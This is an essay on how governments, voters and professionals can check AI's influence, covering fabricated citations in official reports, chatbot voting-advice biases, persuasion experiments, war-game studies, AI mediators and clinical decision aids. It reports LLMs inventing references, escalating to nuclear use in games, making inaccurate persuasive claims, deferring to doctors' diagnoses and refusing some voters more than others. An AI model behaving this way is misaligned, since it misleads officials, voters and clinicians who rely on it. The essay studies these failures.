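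In the United States, the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report of May 2025 cited more than 500 sources on the causes of childhood disease. NOTUS's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) found seven that didn't appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of a study on adolescent anxiety, told NOTUS she hadn't written it. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, counts four nonexistent papers and three misrepresented ones. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and wouldn't say whether anyone had used AI, but some of the report's web addresses contained text that ChatGPT is known to leave in its output.

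South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026, 16 days after publishing it. At least six of its 67 references were fictitious. The minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to the statement reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026). Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that two officials later acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. The department's director-general traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish, but didn't confirm that the false ones came from there, which would mean that one government had copied another's mistake.

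According to allAfrica, journalists at News24 found that 102 of the 148 references in the South African Department of Home Affairs' white paper on immigration were fake.

In all these cases, people outside the government exposed the problem. That may make officials look more careless than they are, because errors they catch before publication never make the news. But a basic check would have taken little time. An official who looked up three of the white paper's references at random would have had a 97% chance of finding a fake, and ten lookups in the draft AI policy would have given a 64% chance. The MAHA report had seven fakes among its 500 or so sources, so even 20 lookups would have found one only about a quarter of the time. Catching them reliably would have required checking every source, but software can do most of that.

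### Real references, wrong conclusions

Replacing a false reference doesn't repair the argument it was supposed to support. Within hours of the NOTUS story, the White House posted a version of the MAHA report that replaced all seven false references, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Has Been Updated to Replace Citations That Didn’t Exist*. A spokesperson said the substance was unchanged. Deloitte also said its corrections didn't affect its findings. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs withdrew the reference list from its white paper but kept the paper itself, because somebody had apparently added the list after the text was written, according to the department's *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*.

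These statements could be true. The white paper came out of public consultation and discussions between departments, and its drafters may never have relied on the list. But if officials keep a conclusion after its evidence is removed, readers need to know what else supports it. Officials who rush to find new sources for sentences they have already written are also unlikely to look for studies that contradict those sentences.

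Some of the MAHA report's claims changed between versions. The first version said that doctors overprescribed drugs in 25–40% of mild asthma cases, citing a study that didn't exist, and the new version dropped the figures. The first version also cited a real review as evidence that therapy works as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review hadn't examined therapy. Dyer (2025) notes in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* that the corrections introduced new errors, and that several authors whom the report cited accurately said their work didn't support its conclusions. A check that only confirmed that studies exist would have passed both the review and these authors' work.

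A 2026 case shows the difference more clearly. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began requiring programs that receive teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its grant notices cited seven articles to support this. Two appeared to be invented and three weren't in the journals named, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that the real articles HHS may have meant didn't support its claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions.

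In August, Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", inferring this from the pattern of errors. He temporarily blocked the new criteria, but Ertelt (2026) reports in *Judge Lets Trump Admin Defund Planned Parenthood’s Sex Ed Programs for Now* that HHS could keep withholding money from Planned Parenthood's programs.

The policy might have failed even with better references. The law reserves 75% of the grant money for copying programs that rigorous evaluation has already proved effective, but HHS acknowledged in its own notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". A careful reader could have noticed this contradiction without reading any studies.

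Flawed reasoning is usually less obvious. Suppose a city official asks an LLM whether free bus travel would reduce traffic. The LLM cites a real study in which free travel raised passenger numbers by 30%, and concludes that traffic would fall. But most of the new passengers in the study had previously walked. The reference is genuine and the figure is accurate, so the official would find the mistake only by asking how the new passengers had travelled before. If 20 cities ask the same LLM, many could adopt the policy for the same bad reason, and later adopters could cite earlier ones as precedents.

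An expert reviewer can catch this kind of mistake, but doing so takes much longer than looking up a title. A department could have a specialist read the five or six references that matter most to a decision and write down the findings of each before seeing the AI's summary. If she read the summary first, she might see in each study only what the summary had led her to expect.

### Summarizing comments and drafting rules

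The UK government has developed Consult, an AI tool that finds themes in responses to public consultations and sorts the responses by theme. Its first live test was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures that received more than 2,000 responses. The government reported that Consult's results were nearly identical to those of officials, and that the differences had a negligible effect on the themes' ranking.

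That is a sensible test of whether a tool can count common opinions, but officials also hold consultations to learn things they don't know. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a plan to replace paper prescriptions with an app, and 30 of them are rural pharmacists who explain that their clinics often lose their internet connection. The tool files 20 of these under "dislike of technology". If it makes no other mistakes, it has sorted 99.8% of the responses correctly and ranked the themes in the right order, but the minister may never hear about the connection problem.

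Checking a sample would help only a little. A random sample of 500 responses would contain, on average, one of the 20 misfiled ones, and a reviewer would probably treat it as an isolated mistake. Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the work, which is less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. A department could instead plant a few unusual but important comments and see whether they reach the final summary. It should give the same test to its human analysts, who get tired and misfile responses too.

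ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations, and that a presenter had told staff it could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel said the department didn't need perfect rules and wanted ones that were "good enough". Its regulations cover aircraft, trains and pipelines, so a drafting error could set too long an interval between inspections or omit an exception for an older type of brake.

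Several people could still catch such an error. The department's engineers can read the draft, the White House reviews major rules, and US agencies must usually publish proposed rules and respond to significant comments. These checks depend on people who know the subject and have time to read, and the same engineers will have less time for each draft if drafts arrive much faster. The comment period also offers less protection if companies and campaign groups use the same LLM to analyze the draft, since it may fail to detect its own mistake or rate its own reasoning as sound.

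### Decisions about individuals

Two scandals show how much harm one error can do when a government applies it to individuals. Neither involved an LLM.

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt compared people's welfare payments with their tax records. The tax records often showed only annual income, so the system divided it evenly among the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and the government demanded money back. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people, who had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing.

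In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. It often demanded the full amount because of a small mistake. A computer model helped choose whom to investigate, partly based on whether they had Dutch citizenship. Staff who reviewed high-risk cases couldn't see why the model had given a high score. The highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rule until 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

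Reliance on LLMs could make this kind of error harder to find. Robodebt applied one formula to everybody, so a lawyer who understood one debt could understand hundreds of thousands of others. An LLM could write a different explanation for each person, mentioning their job and missing payslips, even if every decision rested on the same misreading of the law. It might also have given the Dutch reviewers, who had a score without a reason, a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the score. But an LLM could help people understand and challenge a decision, which few Robodebt victims could do alone.

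LLMs may also adopt one profession's view of a vague rule. Polish disability boards decide whether a person needs long-term help because she can't meet her "basic life needs" alone. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged fictional cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions. Each expert judged ten cases, rating how well the person functioned and deciding whether she needed long-term help.

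The physicians and psychologists gave similar ratings, but the physicians approved help in an average of 3.7 cases and the psychologists in 5.4. The LLMs approved it in an average of 3.6. Interviews suggested that the two professions differed because they defined "basic life needs" differently. Most physicians took the term to mean things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. Most of the LLMs gave definitions like the physicians'.

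The researchers also tested for two familiar biases by putting a person's difficulties at the start of a description and by attaching an unhappy photograph to it. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the LLMs. Neither group's ratings of how well people functioned predicted who they thought needed help, so the LLMs were no more consistent than the experts on this measure. The LLMs scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about willingness to admit mistakes, but higher scores weren't associated with more consistent decisions.

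The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate bias. The LLMs also received only brief instructions, and a prompt that explained the broader view of disability might have changed their answers. The study does not show that the psychologists were right, but on these figures, following the physicians' reading would deny help to about 170 more people in every 1,000 similar cases than following the psychologists'. Polish boards include several professions partly so that different views are heard, but an LLM consulted as an independent second opinion would usually have agreed with the physicians.

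### Advice in an international crisis

In a military crisis, leaders may have minutes to decide and no chance to correct a mistake. Researchers have had LLMs play war games to study what advice the models might give.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 20 of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model ever surrendered or fully accepted its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models it tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

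These results don't show how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The models were playing leaders in a game about nuclear confrontation, with nothing real at stake, and they may have treated it as fiction. Newer models have also replaced them. A fairer test would have people play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made a similar comparison, between 214 national security experts and LLM-simulated teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the LLMs broadly agreed, but they differed on particular actions, and the LLMs could be more aggressive.

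The games are more useful for finding patterns that several models share. If rival governments both consult LLMs that rarely suggest backing down, both leaders may miss the option that could end the crisis. A government could test for this by running the same scenario with and without a deadline and checking whether any change in the advice is justified.

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, worry that commanders will make the opposite mistake and reject a brilliant plan because they don't understand it. They cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and questioned the system's logic, which slowed their decisions. They propose a check borrowed from artillery, where crews fire only when independent calculations agree. Several separately developed AIs would analyze the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if they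 agreed. Disagreement would prompt a human review.

The AIs may not be independent. Chen found that models from different companies tend to err on the same questions, so several of them could converge on the same bad plan. Artillery crews can also see where their shells land, but a government can't test its response to a nuclear crisis in the real world. Disagreement between the AIs is still a good reason to stop, and a much stronger one than agreement is to proceed.

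### Is human policy advice any better?

Governments also made shared mistakes long before they had AI. In 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and several allied governments believed the same. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. A presidential commission later found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about these weapons. The analysts had shared assumptions and sometimes sources, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Officials in the same ministry often have similar educations and read the same think-tank reports, and they know which options their minister dislikes.

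An LLM could widen the range of policy options that officials consider. An official with two days to write a briefing could ask how 20 other countries have handled a problem, including those whose languages she can't read, or ask for the best case against her minister's plan. But the LLM may suggest the same new options to every official. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found something similar when they gave some writers story ideas from an LLM. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative on average, but the stories were more alike than those of writers who had worked alone. Policy briefings are very different from very short stories, so a government would have to test this for itself. It could ask ten departments to list their options before and after consulting an LLM, then compare the total number of different options in the two sets of lists.

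More options and better analysis help only if officials are willing to use them. A current LLM given Robodebt's formula and the welfare law would probably flag that averaging a year's income can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method didn't fit the law, and the scheme went ahead anyway.

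## Checking AI's influence on voters and public debate

Voters can remove a government that ignores good advice. To use that power well, they need accurate information and arguments from people who see a problem differently, and many now get both from AI. A survey by the media regulator Ofcom found that one in five people in Britain use AI to get news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*).

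### Why debate needs different starting points

In deliberation, people discuss a decision, give each other reasons and sometimes change their minds. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, contrast this with adding up the preferences people already have. Deliberation works best when people start with different views and information, because otherwise they have little to learn from each other. They must also be able to explain their reasons so that others can weigh their conclusions.

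Suppose a town is debating whether to close its main street to cars. A pharmacist knows that many of her customers can't walk far, and a bus driver knows that the detour runs past a school. Before the meeting, both ask the same chatbot about the plan and get the same sensible paragraph about air quality and shop revenue. If they repeat it at the meeting, the town may never hear about the customers or the school. If somebody asks the pharmacist why she expects revenue to rise, she may have no answer, because she never worked it out herself.

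Without deceiving anyone, the chatbot gave its users a finished answer before they had thought about the question, which is what most people want from a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot could instead confirm the view each person started with. That would preserve disagreement, but people would get less practice defending their views against objections.

Enríquez and colleagues also describe *correlation neglect*, the tendency to treat sources that share an origin as independent. A voter who hears the same argument from ten neighbors may count it as ten confirmations, even if all ten got it from one chatbot. A majority vote among those neighbors would hardly be more reliable than the chatbot.

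### Voting advice

In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four popular chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that show voters which parties fit their views. *AP warns* (2025) reports that in more than 56% of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) first, even when a user's answers exactly matched that party's positions.

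Chatbots used as voting aids gave PVV as the top choice in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). In the Dutch election a week later, the two parties together won less than 30% of the vote, and CDA won about 12%.

The effect on the election result depends on how many people ask AI for voting advice and how many follow it. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. If 10% of all voters asked a chatbot, a fifth of them followed its advice, and those followers would otherwise have voted like everyone else, PVV's share would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point (2% × (30% − 17%)). That is a very small shift, but PVV finished only about 0.3 points behind the winning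 party, D66.

Real voters may be harder to persuade. A trial by Velez, Green and Sevi (2025) found that chatbots offering voting advice informed young unaligned voters but seldom swayed them.

Tests from three elections in 2026 found similar problems, though the favored parties differed. For Denmark's election, researchers created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a voting quiz and asked several LLMs to recommend parties to each one. The LLMs recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Some LLMs never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

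In Hungary, the civil liberties group Liberties gave ChatGPT and Gemini five sets of beliefs, each matching one party's positions. Simon reports in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that both systems often failed to pick the matching party and that they gave different answers to identical prompts. Some of the errors were therefore random and would partly cancel out across many voters. But the errors about Tisza, the opposition party that went on to win a two-thirds majority, were more systematic. GMX reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza 90% of the time when given the profile that matched the party. That percentage is imprecise because Liberties ran each profile only ten times per system for each type of question.

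The Japanese test was much larger. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 requests from invented voters to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the final week of the campaign. Each voter had a gender and a home region, and most also had an opinion on one issue. When a voter opposed an amendment to the constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, even though two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, opposed the amendment just as strongly. Four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern after the election.

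Each voter in that test may have received reasonable advice, because the Communist Party did share her view. But if 1,000 such voters ask and nearly all are given the same party's name, that party gains an advantage over two others that fit equally well. A chatbot could avoid this by listing every party that fits.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models can read. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI systems, while major Japanese news outlets block them. This explanation is plausible, but their data suggest it is incomplete. The two versions of xAI's Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet had the strongest tendency to recommend the Communist Party. Researchers could test the explanation by blocking the party's site and asking the same questions again.

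The Japanese results also don't fit a general left-wing bias. When the invented voters gave no opinion, three of the five models recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party more often than any other party. Refusals weren't neutral either, since GPT-5 Mini refused to answer 21.1% of voters with right-leaning opinions and 16.4% of those with left-leaning ones, while Grok never refused.

### News and political facts

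In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published an audit of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public service media organizations judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major factual errors in 20%, according to DW, one of the broadcasters involved. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing (MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*).

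The 45% figure includes true statements with a missing or misleading attribution, though it is often quoted as if almost half of the answers were false. The audit also didn't test how accurate an impression people would get from a search engine or a newspaper. And the broadcasters who ran it compete with AI assistants for audiences.

The audit is now out of date. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still relying on the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other organizations have run newer tests. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini,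 Claude and Grok.

Questions about how to vote have clearer answers. In June 2026, for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary questions about topics such as registration and voting by mail. Of the English answers to these, 12% were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

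In Spanish, 55% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Every model did worse in Spanish, so a voter who checked one chatbot's Spanish answer against another's would still have worse information than an English speaker. The researchers chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so error rates elsewhere may be lower. They offer their data to other researchers, who could use it to measure how often several models gave the same wrong answer about a rule.

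The other five questions for each state contained false or misleading claims, such as rumors about voting machines. All six models refuted most of these claims, and none affirmed more than 4% of them in English. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. They asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). That matters because about 60% of Americans say they read such summaries, while only about 10%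 get news from chatbots, according to figures cited by de la Fuente and colleagues.

These audits grade answers but don't measure what people believe after reading them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured this in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In a series of trials, it randomly assigned 2,858 people to research political issues with a chatbot or by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and the two groups improved about equally. The result held across several models and ways of instructing them. In a separate survey, 13% of eligible UK voters said that in the week before the 2024 election they had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote.

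This trial is the best evidence that switching from search engines to chatbots doesn't leave voters less informed. But it compares averages, which can match even if chatbot users all pick up the same false belief and people who search the web pick up different ones. Researchers could check for this in the trial's data by counting how often two people in the same group ended up with the same false belief.

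### Political persuasion

The chatbots in these tests had no instructions to favor a party. A campaign, government or developer could give an LLM such instructions, and two large studies from 2025 measured how well that works.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs, which argued for a particular position, and then rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with a control group's and checked the accuracy of the LLMs' claims. They then estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

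| | Average LLM setup tested | Most persuasive combination (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

On these figures, someone who talked to the average LLM heard roughly one inaccurate claim, and someone who talked to the most persuasive one would hear roughly seven. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. Giving people a lot of information worked best, and the methods that made LLMs more persuasive generally made them less accurate. An LLM that has to produce four times as many claims may run out of good ones, so this doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones.

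Some of the change lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*). Before the 2024 US presidential election, an LLM arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, the LLMs moved opposing voters by about ten points. These effects were larger than earlier studies usually found for video advertisements. The LLMs mainly used facts and evidence, but in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

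Both studies measured the opinions people stated after a conversation they had agreed to have. Outside a study, many voters would close a chatbot that started campaigning. Rival campaigns might also cancel each other out, as their advertisements partly do now. The greater danger to a whole electorate is a hidden instruction in a chatbot that people already use for other things. If such an instruction moved a tenth of voters by ten points and 40% of that effect lasted, the average shift across all voters would be 0.4 points, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

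Persuasion by evidence can also be good for democracy. If an LLM changes a voter's mind with accurate facts she hadn't considered, it has done what a good opponent in a debate does. The experiments don't show how many participants could later explain why they changed their minds.

### AI mediators

An LLM can also help people who disagree find something they can all accept. The best-tested example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and built mainly at Google DeepMind. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

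Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each writes a short opinion. One LLM uses the opinions to draft a set of, say, 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each of the five would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants vote on the statements that do best. They then write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce revised statements for a final vote. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

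In the original experiments, published in 2024, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterward. The first statements weighted minority and majority views in proportion to their numbers, but the statements after the round of criticism gave minority views more than proportional weight. DeepMind researchers ran these experiments on their own system but published the data so others can check the results.

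Supporters want such systems because deliberation among people is slow and expensive. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, so they leave out nearly everybody affected by a decision. Tessler and colleagues describe this problem using the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, in which it is hard to include many people, give them an equal voice and have them think carefully all at once. Enríquez and colleagues argue that LLMs could help by summarizing thousands of contributions, translating them and helping people put their views into words. They want people to reach the conclusions themselves, and warn that LLM summaries often underrepresent minority views.

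Critics fear that such systems will produce agreement among people who haven't reasoned with each other. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces a handbook on the subject, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) describe a tension between expanding deliberation and keeping it authentic. In one of the handbook's chapters, Ahn and colleagues argue that democracy must remain a human practice of judgment, disagreement and responsibility.

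The Habermas Machine shows why this worry is reasonable. Participants write to the system instead of to each other, and the system looks for wording they will like. Everyone might endorse the sentence "Young people deserve a real say in decisions that affect them", but some would take it to mean votes at 16 and others would take it to mean better youth councils. They would have agreed on a sentence without settling the question or hearing each other's reasons.

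But participants do have to write an opinion and criticize a draft, which is more than most people do before they vote. Human mediators write vague compromises too. An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the AI mediator, talk to each other directly or just read a finished statement, then ask everyone for the best argument against their own view. If those who used the mediator did no better than those who only read the statement, the critics would be right that the process produces agreement without much reasoning. If they did as well as the people who talked to each other, the case for using AI mediators with thousands of people would be much stronger.

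### Is public opinion converging?

If AI is making a whole population think alike, the range of opinions should narrow, and people should move toward the answers the AI gives. A change in average opinion isn't enough evidence, because if everybody moves four points to the left, they still disagree as much as before. Narrowing alone could have another cause, such as a war or a good argument.

Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, and a popular chatbot's answers correspond to 50. If a fifth of the population uses it and each user moves a tenth of the way toward 50, the standard deviation among users falls to 27, but in the whole population it falls only to about 29.4. Polls of 1,000 people before and after the change would probably not detect such a small drop. Comparing 1,000 users with 1,000 nonusers would probably reveal the difference,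 but people who choose to use chatbots may have had more similar views to begin with.

A convincing study would therefore give some people, chosen at random, regular access to a chatbot and follow them and the people without access for months. It should also assign different chatbots to different people. If the opinions of each chatbot's users moved toward that chatbot's answers, the chatbots would be the likely cause. The study should record people's reasons as well as their opinions, because people can still disagree about a policy while their arguments for and against it become more alike.

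Nobody appears to have measured convergence in this way across a population. Spiro detected no influence from LLMs on forecasters, but that study was small and forecasters are an unusual group. The closest result comes from the Habermas Machine, which its developers tested on a demographically representative UK sample. Separate groups shifted in the same direction on some topics. The groups may have found the same good arguments, or the system may have pushed them all the same way. Repeating the test with human mediators and with LLMs from other companies would help show which explanation is right.

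## Helping professionals question AI advice and keep their skills

Professionals can correct an AI's mistake only if they look for it and know enough to recognize it. The way their employer sets up the software partly determines whether they look. Their ability to recognize a mistake depends on their training and on how much work they still do without AI.

### Committing to an answer first

*Cognitive forcing* means making people pause or commit to an answer before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. A common form with AI is software that hides the chatbot's answer until users have entered their own.

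Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested answers, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion, and these three methods worked about equally well.

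| Ingredient identified correctly | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong, though people still did better on those meals without AI. But overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing probably also made people reject some good advice. Based on these averages, accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. If that loss is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five.

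Participants also tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they used designs they liked less, so staff may ask their employer to remove a feature that is helping them. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from forcing than people who don't, although Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy it were already less likely to follow wrong advice.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three kinds of forcing the study tested reduced the AI's influence.

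Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half answered first and could revise after seeing it. The researchers told all participants that the AI had scored 96% in testing, then made its accuracy fall during the study. It correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

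On the last ten, where the AI was always wrong, participants who saw its verdict first were right 65% of the time, and those who answered first were right only 52%. There were only two possible answers, so people who had already committed to one still ended up agreeing with the AI about half the time. Their unaided answers were as accurate at the end as at the start, but they lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had got worse.

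A real AI would rarely fail so fast or so completely, and the last ten recordings had mismatched sound and pictures. But the experiment shows that people can work out the right answer and then abandon it. When the AI was 90% accurate, participants averaged only 81%, so they rejected good advice too.

For a commitment to help, it must also cover the decision that matters. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports on residents (doctors in specialist training) who read breast scans alongside misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. Software that has doctors record what they see should therefore also have them record what they would do about it.

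It could also ask why she changed her mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who revised their reading of a mammogram sometimes did so because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes just because they trusted it more than themselves. A colleague can check her reason only if it refers to something on the scan.

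### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared giving physicians advice from a customized version of GPT-4 before and after they answered. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and suggested next steps first. In the other, physicians answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. Both groups could see a summary of where they and the AI disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

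| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect patients most directly, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. They also took about a minute less per case, or a minute and a half less after Everett and colleagues excluded physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. For a doctor who consults an AI on 20 cases a day, answering first would add 19 to 31 minutes.

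These results are good evidence for structured AI help but weak evidence for showing the AI's answer first. The AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who saw its answer early mostly saw good advice. Even so, when physicians answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (about 8%) and rose in 52.

Having the doctor go first has another drawback, because the AI can defer to the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when it hadn't seen them and 48% of the time when it had, despite instructions to do its own analysis. Doctors may therefore mistake a repeat of their own diagnoses for an independent second opinion.

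In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how a doctor's notes affect AI diagnoses. They gave 21 versions of eight models 61 published cases, along with notes from an imaginary doctor who had not considered the right diagnosis. On average, the models listed the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than they did without the notes. For GPT-4o the drop was 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. When the notes came from an expert who had listed the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 points more often, though some of that gain came from repeating the expert's answer.

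Software could avoid the problem by recording the doctor's answer but hiding it from the AI until the AI has given its own. The hospital would then have two independent opinions on every case, and could calculate how often its staff were right before they saw the advice and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it. The trials so far don't reliably show that answering first improves people's decisions, so the second opinion and these measurements are better reasons to have them do it.

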